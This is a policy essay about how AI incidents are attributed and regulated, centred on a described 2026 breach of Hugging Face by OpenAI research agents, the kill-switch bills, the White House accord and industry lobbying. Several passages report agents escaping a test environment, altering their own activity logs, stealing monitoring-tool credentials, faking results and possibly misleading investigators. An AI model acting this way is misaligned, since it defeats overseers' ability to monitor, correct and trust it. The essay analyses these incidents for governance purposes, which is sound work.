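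A real case came closer to this danger in February 1998, when intruders broke into American military computers while the United States was preparing for possible air strikes on Iraq. Some of the traffic passed through the United Arab Emirates, and officials suspected that Iraq was behind the break-ins. Within weeks, investigators traced them to two teenagers in California and a young Israeli hacker. The timing had made it easy to believe that Iraq was responsible, but the United States had not retaliated against it for the intrusions.

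People can also mistake the maker of a model for the attacker. Vinh Nguyen of the Council on Foreign Relations had expected the first attack of this kind to come from criminals. He suggested in *How the OpenAI-Hugging Face Hack May Affect the Geopolitics of AI Governance* (Hendrix, 2026) that if criminals used a Chinese open-weight model against Americans, the reaction might focus on Chinese models, even though the Chinese government might have had nothing to do with the attack.

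### How governments attribute cyberattacks

Investigators begin with technical traces, such as the attackers' code, the servers they used, their working hours and their choice of targets. A careful attacker can fake some of these. The malware that disrupted the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea contained false clues pointing to North Korea, but American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers with the attack.

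Intelligence agencies can add evidence from intercepted messages, human sources or access to the attackers' own networks. The New York Times reported in January 2015 that American spies had been inside North Korean networks before the Sony attack, which helped to explain the government's confidence in blaming North Korea. Such evidence is often the strongest, but a government that publishes it may lose the source, so outsiders have to trust the conclusion without being able to check it.

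Accusing a state is a political decision. The Obama administration never formally accused China of stealing the government's personnel files, and other governments may wait for allies to agree before naming a culprit.

American intelligence agencies express probability and confidence separately. They use "likely" for a probability of 55 to 80 per cent, "very likely" for 80 to 95 per cent, and "almost certain" for 95 to 99 per cent. They rate their confidence as low, moderate or high according to the quality of the evidence. In January 2017, for example, the CIA and the FBI had high confidence that Russia had tried to help Donald Trump win the presidency, while the National Security Agency had moderate confidence. A government that retaliated whenever it thought a suspect "very likely" guilty could punish the wrong state up to one time in five.

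AI could make some of this evidence less useful. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) argues that unpredictable agents complicate attribution and spread moral responsibility among users, toolmakers and third parties. Analysts may also learn less about a programmer's habits from code that a model wrote. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) adds that investigators' categories, such as states, criminals and insiders, cover only human adversaries. An analyst with no category for a rogue agent may attribute its actions to the nearest human suspect.

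*Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) warns that AI could end the kind of confident attribution that satellites and nuclear forensics provide after a nuclear attack. This is most plausible when a state runs its own model, because no outside company would hold the logs.

### Wrong suspects in Matsumoto and Maryland

Investigators of chemical and biological attacks have also blamed the wrong people. After the sarin attack in Matsumoto in June 1994, Japanese police focused on Yoshiyuki Kono, a resident who had called for help when his wife collapsed. They searched his home and found chemicals he kept for photography and gardening, and much of the press treated him as guilty. Scientists identified the gas as sarin within days. Kono could not have made sarin from those chemicals, but he remained under suspicion until after the Tokyo attack nine months later.

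By the end of 1994, police had found traces of sarin production near an Aum Shinrikyo compound. No one can know whether they would have stopped the Tokyo attack if they had focused on the sect sooner. But the mistake shows how investigators can fix on whoever is nearest when they have never seen that kind of attack.

The anthrax inquiry took much longer. In October 2001 ABC News reported, citing unnamed sources, that the spores contained an additive linked to Iraq's weapons programme, but further tests did not support this. In August 2002 Attorney General John Ashcroft publicly called Steven Hatfill, a former researcher at the army's biodefence laboratory in Maryland, a "person of interest". Hatfill had not sent the letters. He sued the government, which settled in 2008 for about $5.8 million.

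The FBI then focused on Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher at the same laboratory. Genetic tests linked the spores in the letters to a flask in his care. Investigators also cited his late nights in the laboratory before the mailings and said he had tried to mislead them with a false sample. Ivins killed himself in July 2008, before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the evidence. The Justice Department closed the case in 2010 and named him as the sole attacker.

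In 2011 a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, reviewed the laboratory work. It found that the genetic evidence was consistent with the flask being the source but did not prove it, and that science alone could not establish where the spores came from. The FBI replied that its case had never rested on science alone. More than 100 people had access to the flask or to spores taken from it, so even a perfect match would have identified the source of the spores but not who sent them. Matching an attack to a particular AI model would also not identify the person responsible, and there would be far more possible users to investigate.

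### The changing account of the flash crash

Investigators of the May 2010 flash crash had detailed records and still disagreed about the cause. The American regulators' report traced the fall to one firm's large sale of futures and did not mention Navinder Sarao, a trader who worked from his parents' house in west London.

British police arrested Sarao in April 2015 at the request of American prosecutors, who accused him of spoofing. Spoofing means placing orders with the intention of cancelling them before anyone accepts them. Sarao's program showed other traders large offers to sell, which made prices seem likely to fall. The authorities said this contributed to the crash. Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016, and in 2020 a judge in Chicago sentenced him to a year of home confinement.

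Sarao's guilty plea did not settle what caused the crash. He had used similar methods on many other days when the market did not collapse. Eric Aldrich, Joseph Grundfest and Gregory Laughlin later studied detailed trading data and thought it highly unlikely that his orders had caused the fall. They considered the large sale, in an already fragile market, a sufficient explanation. Both may still have contributed, since his spoofing could have weakened the market before the sale caused most of the fall.

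The arrest turned an apparent accident into a partly criminal case almost five years later, after regulators had already introduced new trading pauses. With AI agents, an order record would show what each program sold and when, but not why. To find out why, investigators would also need the models, their instructions and the information they had received, and firms might regard all of these as trade secrets.

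### Better records and independent investigators

Chocron and colleagues propose a way to trace an agent to the account that runs it. An authority acting for the victim plants something distinctive where the agent will read it, such as an unusual reference code on a web page. The agent passes the code to its model, so it appears in the model provider's logs. The authority then gives the provider the code and a short time window, and the provider searches for the matching account. If the operator filters out strange codes, the authority can hide the signal in the subject and style of the text, which the operator cannot remove without making the agent worse at its task.

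The method traced agents reliably in tests, but it covers only models that a provider hosts and logs, and it assumes the provider is honest. In the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI was both the provider and the operator, so Hugging Face would have been asking the culprit to search its own records. Keeping detailed logs for longer would also help investigators, but it would somewhat reduce ordinary users' privacy.

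Compulsory reporting would reduce companies' freedom to stay silent about incidents. In *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, Ortega (2025) proposes requiring developers to notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident. The agency could examine the system and require every relevant developer to fix similar weaknesses. Ortega models these powers on American rules for aviation, nuclear power and dangerous biological research.

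The 24-hour deadline in Ortega's proposal would have made little difference in July, because OpenAI went public the day after it found the link. The longer delay came earlier, when OpenAI's monitoring failed to reveal what the agents were doing. The proposal also covers only publicly deployed systems, and the model that led the attack was an internal prototype. A stronger rule would cover internal tests and require developers to monitor them well enough to notice an escape.

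Others want an AI equivalent of the National Transportation Safety Board, the independent American agency that investigates air crashes. Its staff have a legal right to examine wreckage and flight recorders, and airlines and manufacturers can supply expertise but do not write the conclusions. METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst AI incidents, and to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. METR has documented 44 cases of agents acting against their users' intentions, escaping test environments or faking results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

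The outside investigation of OpenAI fell well short of that. OpenAI set the period it covered, agreed the seven questions in advance and could remove any non-public information from the published account. The investigators spent six days at the company and received about 1,300 agent transcripts. They could not question the main model, which OpenAI had deactivated for safety. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* objected that OpenAI was taking credit for an independent inquiry while imposing very restrictive terms. Wijk and colleagues themselves called their access an excellent precedent. The investigation did produce a finding that corrected OpenAI's first account of the motive.

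Delangue asked OpenAI to release the details of the hack for others to study, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. Developers have some good reasons not to publish everything, because the details could expose customers' data or help someone repeat the attack. But a company can give the same reasons to hide its own mistakes, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether it is doing so without seeing the records. Nor do these reasons justify withholding the details from a government board that can keep secrets.

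Legal access would not solve every problem either. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had altered parts of their own activity records in about 7 per cent of the transcripts. The alterations they found were small tests, but the researchers could not rule out others. They also had far too much material to read, so they relied heavily on AI to analyse it. The model they used, GPT-5.6 Sol, had taken part in the attack, and they could not rule out that some of its analysis was deliberately misleading.

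## Whether the new rules address the cause

Knowing what caused an incident helps to prevent another only if the rules that follow address that cause. A simple test is to ask whether a rule, had it already been in force, would have covered whoever was responsible, the AI system involved, and the stage at which things went wrong, such as training, internal testing or release. The test should also ask whether the action it required would have come in time.

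OpenAI was responsible for the Hugging Face breach, which happened during a test and mainly involved a research model that OpenAI used only internally. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents using an improvised message board to move through the company's network, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. On-call staff decided that the test could continue, and the main phase of the attack began 11 days later. A rule that fitted this incident would have to cover internal tests and require someone to act on such a warning.

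### The kill-switch bills

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), the House bill, applies to companies that operate an AI system developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power, offer it to others, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. OpenAI did not offer its research model to anyone. The bill might still cover that model if officials decided that OpenAI qualified because of its commercial products, then applied the duties to all its large models. On a narrower reading, even a new commercial model could be exempt at first, because it would have earned nothing the year before. The Secretary of Homeland Security would have to update the definitions every year and could settle the question.

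The bill's exclusion for testing is a bigger obstacle, because an incident counts only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means adversarial testing in a controlled environment, so officials could argue that the exclusion ended when the agents escaped. OpenAI could reply that the agents were still undergoing structured testing, which the bill does not define. If officials won, the breach could qualify even though it injured nobody, because the bill's definition of loss of control includes a model pursuing a goal its developer did not intend.

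Companies would have 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it. If that period had started with the alert of 27 June, OpenAI's report would have been due on 12 July, during the attack's peak. A report would have been due before the attack only if the period had started with the warning signs that an OpenAI team noticed in late May.

The emergency power would probably also have come too late, because the bill allows an order only after the Secretary determines that an incident has occurred. OpenAI did not link its agents to the Hugging Face incident until 20 July. By then the agents had also broken into OpenAI's own systems and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. A shutdown mechanism that relied on those systems might not have worked, and the bill proposes only voluntary standards for building one.

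John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act, the Senate's kill-switch bill, would have the same timing problem, because nobody can use an emergency power before recognising the emergency. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* raises this objection to proposals that Congress and California put forward in November. It asks what evidence would trigger a shutdown, who could order one and whether anyone had tested the procedure.

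### Release, audits and reporting

Mark Warner's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*, announced in July, would create an AI Risk Board to work out which capabilities are dangerous. It is separate from Warner's Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, which Ted Cruz blocked on 29 September, according to *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026). The July bill defines a frontier model by what it can do, so OpenAI's research model would probably have qualified. But developers would not have to give the National Security Agency access until 21 days before introducing a model into interstate or foreign commerce. OpenAI had not put its research model on sale, so this duty would not have applied.

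King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* explains that even for a commercial model, which the NSA could examine, the bill would not require government approval before release or make developers fix what the NSA found. The White House's voluntary testing programme also depends on a planned release.

Warner's bill comes closer to covering the breach because its definition of a safety incident includes any event that materially increases the risk to life, health, property or the environment. The message board could have qualified before any harm occurred. But reporting would be voluntary, and OpenAI's staff had not understood how serious the warning was.

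California's Senate Bill 813 and Assembly Bill 1405 deal with the people who assess AI models. An approved assessor might have spotted the weaknesses in OpenAI's test, but approval alone does not give an assessor access to a developer's internal tests. The laws' deadlines of January 2028 and January 2029 are also too late for the incidents of 2026.

Some existing laws fit the breach better than the new proposals do. Since January 2026, California's Senate Bill 53 has required the largest developers to assess catastrophic risks from their internal use of frontier models and send summaries to the state. Herbosch (2026) writes in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI had to report the breach under the EU's AI Act and told the European AI Office about it, but warns that future incidents may fall outside the reporting requirement.

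New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, but loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). A breach like the one at Hugging Face would not meet that condition.

Campaigners noticed the gap around internal models. In a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups asked for compulsory independent audits and more examination of models before companies deploy them, "both internally and externally". This would cover the stage at which the agents escaped. But they escaped during a test with reduced safeguards, so more testing could increase the danger unless the rule also required secure test environments.

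### Four incidents and four broader measures

The same test applies to the heavier responses. The table assumes that each measure took effect in one country six months before the incident, which is long enough to affect recent models but not older ones.

| | Open-weights ban | Compute licensing | Training halt | Sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Terrorist misuse of an open-weight model** | Partial: covers new domestic models, but not foreign ones or old copies | Partial: a licence could forbid publication, with the same gaps | Weak: the group can use a model trained earlier | Weak: the group has little to lose, unless a state backs it |
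| **Rogue agent** | None, if the developer kept the weights private | Strong if the licence covers internal tests, weak if it covers only training | Partial: prevents new models, but not tests of existing ones | None: there is no state to punish |
| **State-sponsored AI cyberattack** | Weak: the attackers can use a hosted model or their own | Weak: foreign developers need no licence | Weak: the attacking state can keep training | Partial: the threat reaches the right state but may not deter it |
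| **Crash driven by AI trading** | Weak: firms can use closed models | Weak: a trading program may need too little computing power to qualify | Weak: firms can keep trading with existing models | None: there is probably no state to punish |

No measure is strong against more than one incident, and all are weak at best against a market crash, for which trading halts are more useful. An international agreement would make some of the measures more effective, especially a ban on open-weight models.

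Compute licensing is the most adaptable of the four, because a government can attach conditions to a licence. Its value against a rogue agent depends almost entirely on those conditions. An authority that approved a training project but did not then monitor how the developer tested the model would have missed the Hugging Face breach.

### Why the rules miss

Although the House kill-switch bill came to represent the scandal, it could not have been a response to it. A draft on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face announced the breach. The timing may also explain why the bill excludes structured testing. Exempting tests makes sense if the aim is to let developers look for dangerous behaviour without triggering an emergency, and the public did not yet know that a test could itself cause one.

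Another proposal fitted the breach more closely. On 25 June, two days before OpenAI's monitoring tool raised its alert, a House bill proposed that developers report their models' dangerous capabilities, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). Nathaniel Moran, the kill-switch bill's Republican sponsor, had introduced an AI Incident Reporting Act in late June, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026). A kill switch is easier to explain to voters than a reporting duty, which may be why it became the better-known response.

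Investigators also tend to finish after politicians have committed to a response. OpenAI published its account of the missed warnings on 26 August, almost five weeks after the kill-switch bill appeared. Congress tightened the rules on laboratories after the anthrax letters, six years before the FBI named its final suspect, who already had authorised access to the bacteria.

Legislators also regulate what they can see and have the power to control. A release has a date and a product that officials can examine, whereas an internal test may leave no trace outside the company. Congress relies heavily on its constitutional power over interstate and foreign commerce, which makes a sale an obvious trigger. But it can also regulate before a sale. The stated purpose of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the other House bill of 23 July, is to oversee both the development and the deployment of frontier AI in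 interstate and foreign commerce.

### Romano and Coffee on laws made in a crisis

Lawyers have argued about this problem since the American accounting scandals of 2001 and 2002. The energy company Enron collapsed in December 2001, and the telecoms company WorldCom admitted a huge accounting fraud the following June. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act within weeks, with only three votes against it in the House and none in the Senate.

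In a 2005 article, Roberta Romano, a law professor at Yale, argued that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act's main rules on corporate governance were ill-conceived. She wrote that advocates had presented old proposals as responses to the crisis, and that Congress had adopted them with little debate. For example, the act required audit committees, which oversee a company's accounts, to consist entirely of independent directors. Enron already had an audit committee chaired by an accounting professor, and Romano found that most of the available research gave little reason to expect fully independent committees to improve companies' performance.

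Romano's argument also shows that a rule can pass the test of fit, by covering the right company at the right stage, and still do little good. The act barred accounting firms from selling many kinds of consulting to companies they audited. This rule addressed an apparent cause of the scandal, because Enron had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, more for other services than for the audit. But most studies had not found that such services made audits worse.

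Romano later proposed that crisis laws expire after a few years unless Congress renewed them. By then investigators would have finished, and legislators could keep what worked.

John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia, replied in 2012 that serious financial reform is rarely possible without a crisis. The benefits are spread over millions of investors, who have little reason to organise, while the costs fall on a few firms that do. A crash briefly makes voters angry enough to overcome this imbalance. Once the anger fades, the firms regain their influence and work to weaken the rules. Coffee therefore opposed making laws expire automatically, which would give the firms a chance to defeat a law when few people were paying attention.

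Romano and Coffee disagree mainly about when a law is most likely to be distorted. Romano worries about the rush during a crisis, and Coffee about the neglect afterwards. Both dangers apply to AI. The kill-switch bill's exclusion for testing supports Romano's concern about ready-made proposals. The Senate talks collapsed within weeks, which suggests that waiting for a complete investigation can result in no law.

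A rule can survive regular review. Japan has repeatedly renewed its surveillance of Aum Shinrikyo, although no powerful industry was lobbying to end it. The kill-switch bill proposes a different compromise, in which Congress would create the power at once and the Secretary would revise the definitions every year. These revisions could correct a poor fit after an investigation, but a Secretary who opposed regulation could use them to narrow the law.

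### When a poor fit is acceptable

A rule can be worthwhile even if it would not have prevented the incident that led to it. The drug thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly outside the United States, where regulators had not approved it for sale. In 1962 Congress responded with a law best known for requiring companies to prove that new drugs worked. Thalidomide did work as a sedative, so this requirement did not address the cause of the disaster. The requirement came from a Senate inquiry into the drug industry that had begun in 1959, and it became a foundation of modern drug regulation.

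Part of the same law did address the cause, because it tightened the rules for drug trials, through which American doctors had given thalidomide to patients. But in 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that the new requirements had greatly reduced the number of new drugs without making the remaining ones noticeably better.

An incident can also reveal dangers beyond its own cause. After the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic and Meta said their models had also hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios. Commercial models with similar abilities could do the same while millions of people are using them, in which case a kill switch designed for commercial models could be valuable.

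This defence can excuse almost any law, so supporters should name the wider danger they have in mind and apply the four questions to it. If the danger is a commercial model that goes wrong on its developer's servers, the House bill does fairly well. It covers the largest companies and their products after release, and a developer could cut off access within hours. It does badly against a model from a smaller company, or one whose weights people have already downloaded.

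A law that doesn't address the cause of an incident can also do harm by making people think the problem is solved. If Congress had passed the kill-switch bill in September, it might have had little interest in passing another law on internal tests, and the gap that allowed the breach could have remained.

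## How AI developers influence the rules that follow

After an AI incident, legislators get much of their information from the developer, which often holds the logs and gives the first public account. The developer may also have a draft law ready, promise to fix the problem voluntarily, lobby against stricter bills and help fund election campaigns. OpenAI and its executives used most of these methods in 2026.

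A developer's account of an incident can change which problem politicians discuss. OpenAI and the state sponsors of AI safety laws both called the Hugging Face breach a warning shot, but they warned of different dangers. The sponsors, including Bores, said much of the country's digital infrastructure was at risk if researchers could not reliably keep models under control. OpenAI emphasised the prospect of AI speeding up its own development, which had not caused the breach.

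### What would count as capture

In 1971 the economist George Stigler offered an explanation of regulatory capture, in which regulation serves the firms it is meant to govern. He argued that industries often want regulation because it can keep out competitors. A licence requirement, for example, protects people who already have a licence.

A company's support for a rule therefore proves neither that the rule is good nor that it results from capture. In their 2013 book *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Daniel Carpenter and David Moss set a stricter test for capture. An investigator should establish what would have served the public, then show that policy moved away from that towards the industry's interests, and that the industry intended this shift and helped to cause it. They also distinguish strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than it would be with no regulation, from weak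 capture, which makes a rule less useful but still worth having.

Sincere campaigners and self-interested companies can want the same law. The economist Bruce Yandle gave the example of a ban on Sunday alcohol sales. Baptists supported it on moral grounds, and bootleggers supported it because it closed their legal competitors for the day. The best evidence of regulatory capture would be a clause that a company requested, that benefits the company at the public's expense, and that legislators would otherwise have left out.

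### The "Pacing the Frontier" statement

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI admitted that its agents had carried out the breach, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down. In automated AI development, AI systems do the research that produces their successors.

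The 1,224 original signatories included Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces an early count of 546 signatures from Anthropic (roughly 10 per cent of its estimated workforce), 350 from OpenAI (roughly 3 per cent) and 199 from Google (roughly 2 per cent). Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX, was conspicuously missing.

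Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the employees' statement. Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Altman had also talked to White House officials about the need to pace AI development.

The breach gave the statement a larger audience, but its main idea predated the breach. On 4 June, Anthropic had already called for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development. Some politicians went further than the signatories. On 4 August, Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, endorsed the statement and called for "clear, mandatory rules of the road", citing the OpenAI and Anthropic models that had hacked real organisations (Gottheimer (2026), in *Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*).

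Nate Soares of MIRI thought the statement was too mild. He objected that phrases such as "strengthen oversight" made the danger sound like one that ordinary precautions could handle, when many experts think AI could destroy civilisation. Mowshowitz replied that the vague wording was deliberate and had won more signatures.

### OpenAI's appeal to Congress

OpenAI published its plan for federal regulation, *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026), on 3 June, before the breach and a day after the White House created its voluntary review of new models. The plan built on state laws in California, New York and Illinois, and included risk evaluations, independent audits, incident reporting and whistleblower protections. In exchange, Congress would override state laws on frontier safety, as Mowshowitz explains in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*.

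OpenAI wanted the government to evaluate the most capable models before release but not to decide whether a company could release them, according to CSO Online's *OpenAI responds to White House executive order on AI governance* (2026). Under that plan, officials who found a model dangerous could not block its release.

On 9 September OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory national rules based on what models can do. Its appeal, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), used Kingdon's term "policy window". The company wrote that AI-accelerated development "demands more than voluntary commitments", according to Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026). OpenAI now also asked that alignment tests be a compulsory condition of deployment. These tests check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. This request goes further than the June plan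 if someone other than the developer decides whether a model has passed.

The company also announced its support for four California bills, which cover independent safety assessments, standards for AI auditors, children's use of companion chatbots, and screening for biological threats (Washington Examiner, *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation*). Governor Newsom signed two of them that week, so OpenAI's public support came too late to explain why the legislature had passed them. OpenAI calls its strategy "reverse federalism", in which similar state laws prepare the way for a national standard (Lehane, *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*).

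In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen Senate Bill 53, a law it had originally opposed. Fortune (2026) raised the suspicion that the company wanted a "regulatory moat", meaning rules that competitors would struggle to meet.

The New York legislator Alex Bores instead accused technology companies of saying one thing in public and paying lobbyists to do the opposite. He cited OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat compulsory outside audits in states including Massachusetts, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. California's new laws set standards for assessors and auditors, which is less demanding than requiring every large developer to hire one. OpenAI's record could therefore reflect a dislike of compulsory audits, or a preference for one national requirement over many state ones. Its private lobbying on a federal audit bill would be better evidence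 of its motive than its public appeals.

### The White House accord

The industry's influence was clearest in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed on 29 September. Microsoft and Amazon sent representatives to the White House lunch where the executives agreed the accord, but did not sign it.

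The accord describes four layers of oversight, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out in detail. It contained no deadlines until the companies agreed some with the administration's AI task force, which the White House announced on 3 December:

| | What the company should do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| **Internal controls** | Monitor models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and prevent unintended hacking | Publish a plan by 31 December 2026 and have minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
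| **Internal team** | Check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
| **External auditor** | Assess the controls independently | Hire the auditor by 31 December 2026 |
| **Board committee** | Oversee the work and receive the auditors' reports | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the White House's AI task force, which adopted its charter in October (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). The commitments remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

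The accord has no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). The text allows that the steps might become law over time. Amodei said after the meeting that how to address the risks was "still under discussion" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

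There is good evidence that the companies drafted the principles. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told reporters that the industry's leaders wrote them. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traced the idea to a conversation Zuckerberg had at a state dinner for Xi Jinping the week before. Zuckerberg then circulated a draft, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, helped win support for it. Politico confirmed this account with five people familiar with the meeting, two of whom said Huang and administration officials also shaped the text (Stan (2026), in *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*). Most of these sources are anonymous, and Meta declined to comment to Politico.

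Drafting the accord is not enough to meet Carpenter and Moss's test. Trump already opposed binding rules, so he might have chosen a voluntary agreement no matter who drafted it. The Senate's talks on an AI safety bill had also slowed before the lunch, so the accord probably did not cause their failure. The accord could still weaken a later bill if legislators decide that the companies have the problem under control.

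Parts of the accord also come from earlier promises. The Biden administration obtained voluntary safety commitments from seven companies in July 2023 and eight more that September, while it worked on regulation (White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023)). Three years later, Congress had still not turned such commitments into a general law on frontier AI.

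The incidents of 2026 affected what the companies promised. The commitment to prevent unintended hacking followed disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that their models had reached outside systems during tests. The accord covers training as well as deployment, so it fits the Hugging Face breach better than some of the bills in Congress do, but nobody can fine a company that breaks it.

### Campaign money

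AI companies and their investors also spent heavily on the 2026 elections through super PACs, political groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with candidates. One of these groups, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a national law that overrides state rules. Its largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Another, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has significant support from Anthropic.

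These networks' positions do not always match the companies' public ones. OpenAI asked for mandatory federal rules while its president funded a network that backed light ones. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Amodei gave $1 million to Public First, and that Anthropic gave millions to an associated non-profit on condition that it not spend the money on elections. Meta has funded its own super PACs for state elections since 2025.

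The two networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries, including $21.3 million on a single candidate, Alex Bores, who had co-written New York's AI safety law. Leading the Future opposed Bores and Public First supported him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. Bores said the spending had helped draw attention to AI (Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026)).

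AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 congressional races, but most of the Republicans either side backed in the closest races lost, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). In October, Altman said AI money in politics was clearly not working. Leading the Future spent most of its general election money on safe seats, which may have earned it goodwill with future legislators but cannot have changed many results.

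This is weak evidence that the industry can buy elections, but a campaign fund can influence policy without winning any. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) reports that one aim of the spending was to punish politicians who promote state AI rules. If a legislator drops a bill to avoid becoming a target, the spending records won't show it.

### Cartel or collective restraint

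The best-known accusation of capture came from David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was Trump's AI adviser until March and now chairs the president's science council. In September he told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down if they wanted to, but to stop asking for an exemption from competition law "so you can form a cartel". He also accused them of wanting an approval process that would replace product liability, which lets people sue over harm from a defective product (Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). In an interview, he said that fear of AI was "becoming a panic" (CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*).

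The companies' defenders reply that no firm can slow down alone without losing out to its rivals. Suppose two companies each gain 8 if both slow down and 5 if both race. If only one slows down, it gains 3 and its rival gains 10. Whatever the other does, each company gains more by racing, so both race and gain 5, even though each would gain 8 if both slowed down. With a penalty of 3 for racing, a company that races gains 7 if its rival slows down and 2 if its rival races. Slowing down gains 8 and 3 in those cases, so each company does better to slow down.

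This reasoning explains why a company might sincerely ask for a law that binds it. It also suggests that the accord, which has no penalty, will do little to slow a race. But two companies that want to keep prices high face the same problem, since each is tempted to undercut the other. The argument therefore cannot show whether the companies want to reduce a danger or limit competition.

A slowdown in AI development would look less like a cartel if its rules had an independent authority check compliance, let new companies enter the market, and barred the firms from discussing prices. Government involvement alone is not enough. From 1938 to 1978, the US Civil Aeronautics Board controlled air fares and routes and let no new airline join the major carriers.

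The published plans support only part of Sacks's charge. OpenAI's June blueprint did not give the government power to approve releases, and Mowshowitz's summary of it includes liability with no blanket exemptions. The proposal to override state laws is a better reason for suspicion because it would protect companies from stricter state rules, though it could still serve the public if the national standard were strong.

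The American companies' request also depends on their foreign rivals. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States could not pause "because the Chinese won't pause". A domestic penalty would not change a Chinese developer's incentives, so "Pacing the Frontier" calls for an international effort.

### Who would bear the cost

A rule that costs its supporters little deserves more suspicion than one that would hurt them:

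| | Who would pay | Who might gain |
|---|---|---|
| **The White House accord** | The six signatories, though several of the practices were already in place | Signatories that want to avoid a stricter law |
| **Compulsory tests and audits** | Frontier developers, especially those without large safety teams | The public, and large companies that already do the tests |
| **Overriding state laws** | People in states with stricter rules | Developers that operate nationwide |
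| **Product liability** | Developers whose models cause harm, and victims who cannot prove their case | Victims who can |
| **An open-weights ban** | Developers and users of open models | Developers of closed models |
| **A verified slowdown** | Every frontier developer, and customers who wait longer for better models | The public, and companies that would otherwise fall behind |

Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, notes that the leading laboratories already had controls like those in the accord, but that those controls do not always work. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* similarly notes that a well-funded laboratory already meets all of OpenAI's September requests.

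The effect on competitors depends on fixed costs. If testing and audits cost $20 million a year, a company with annual revenue of $50 billion would spend 0.04 per cent of its revenue on them, and one with $100 million would spend 20 per cent. Many of the 2026 bills avoid this problem by exempting smaller developers. With a revenue threshold of $500 million, the smallest company covered would pay 4 per cent, which is noticeable but probably not enough to drive it out of business.

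### How the type of incident changes developers' influence

A developer at fault has the most evidence about the incident but is the least trusted by the public. It also has a reason to present the incident as a problem for the whole industry, because an industry-wide rule would burden its rivals too. OpenAI's rivals could not easily object in 2026, since Anthropic and Meta had disclosed similar incidents. American nuclear operators also responded to Three Mile Island as an industry, by setting up a joint safety body.

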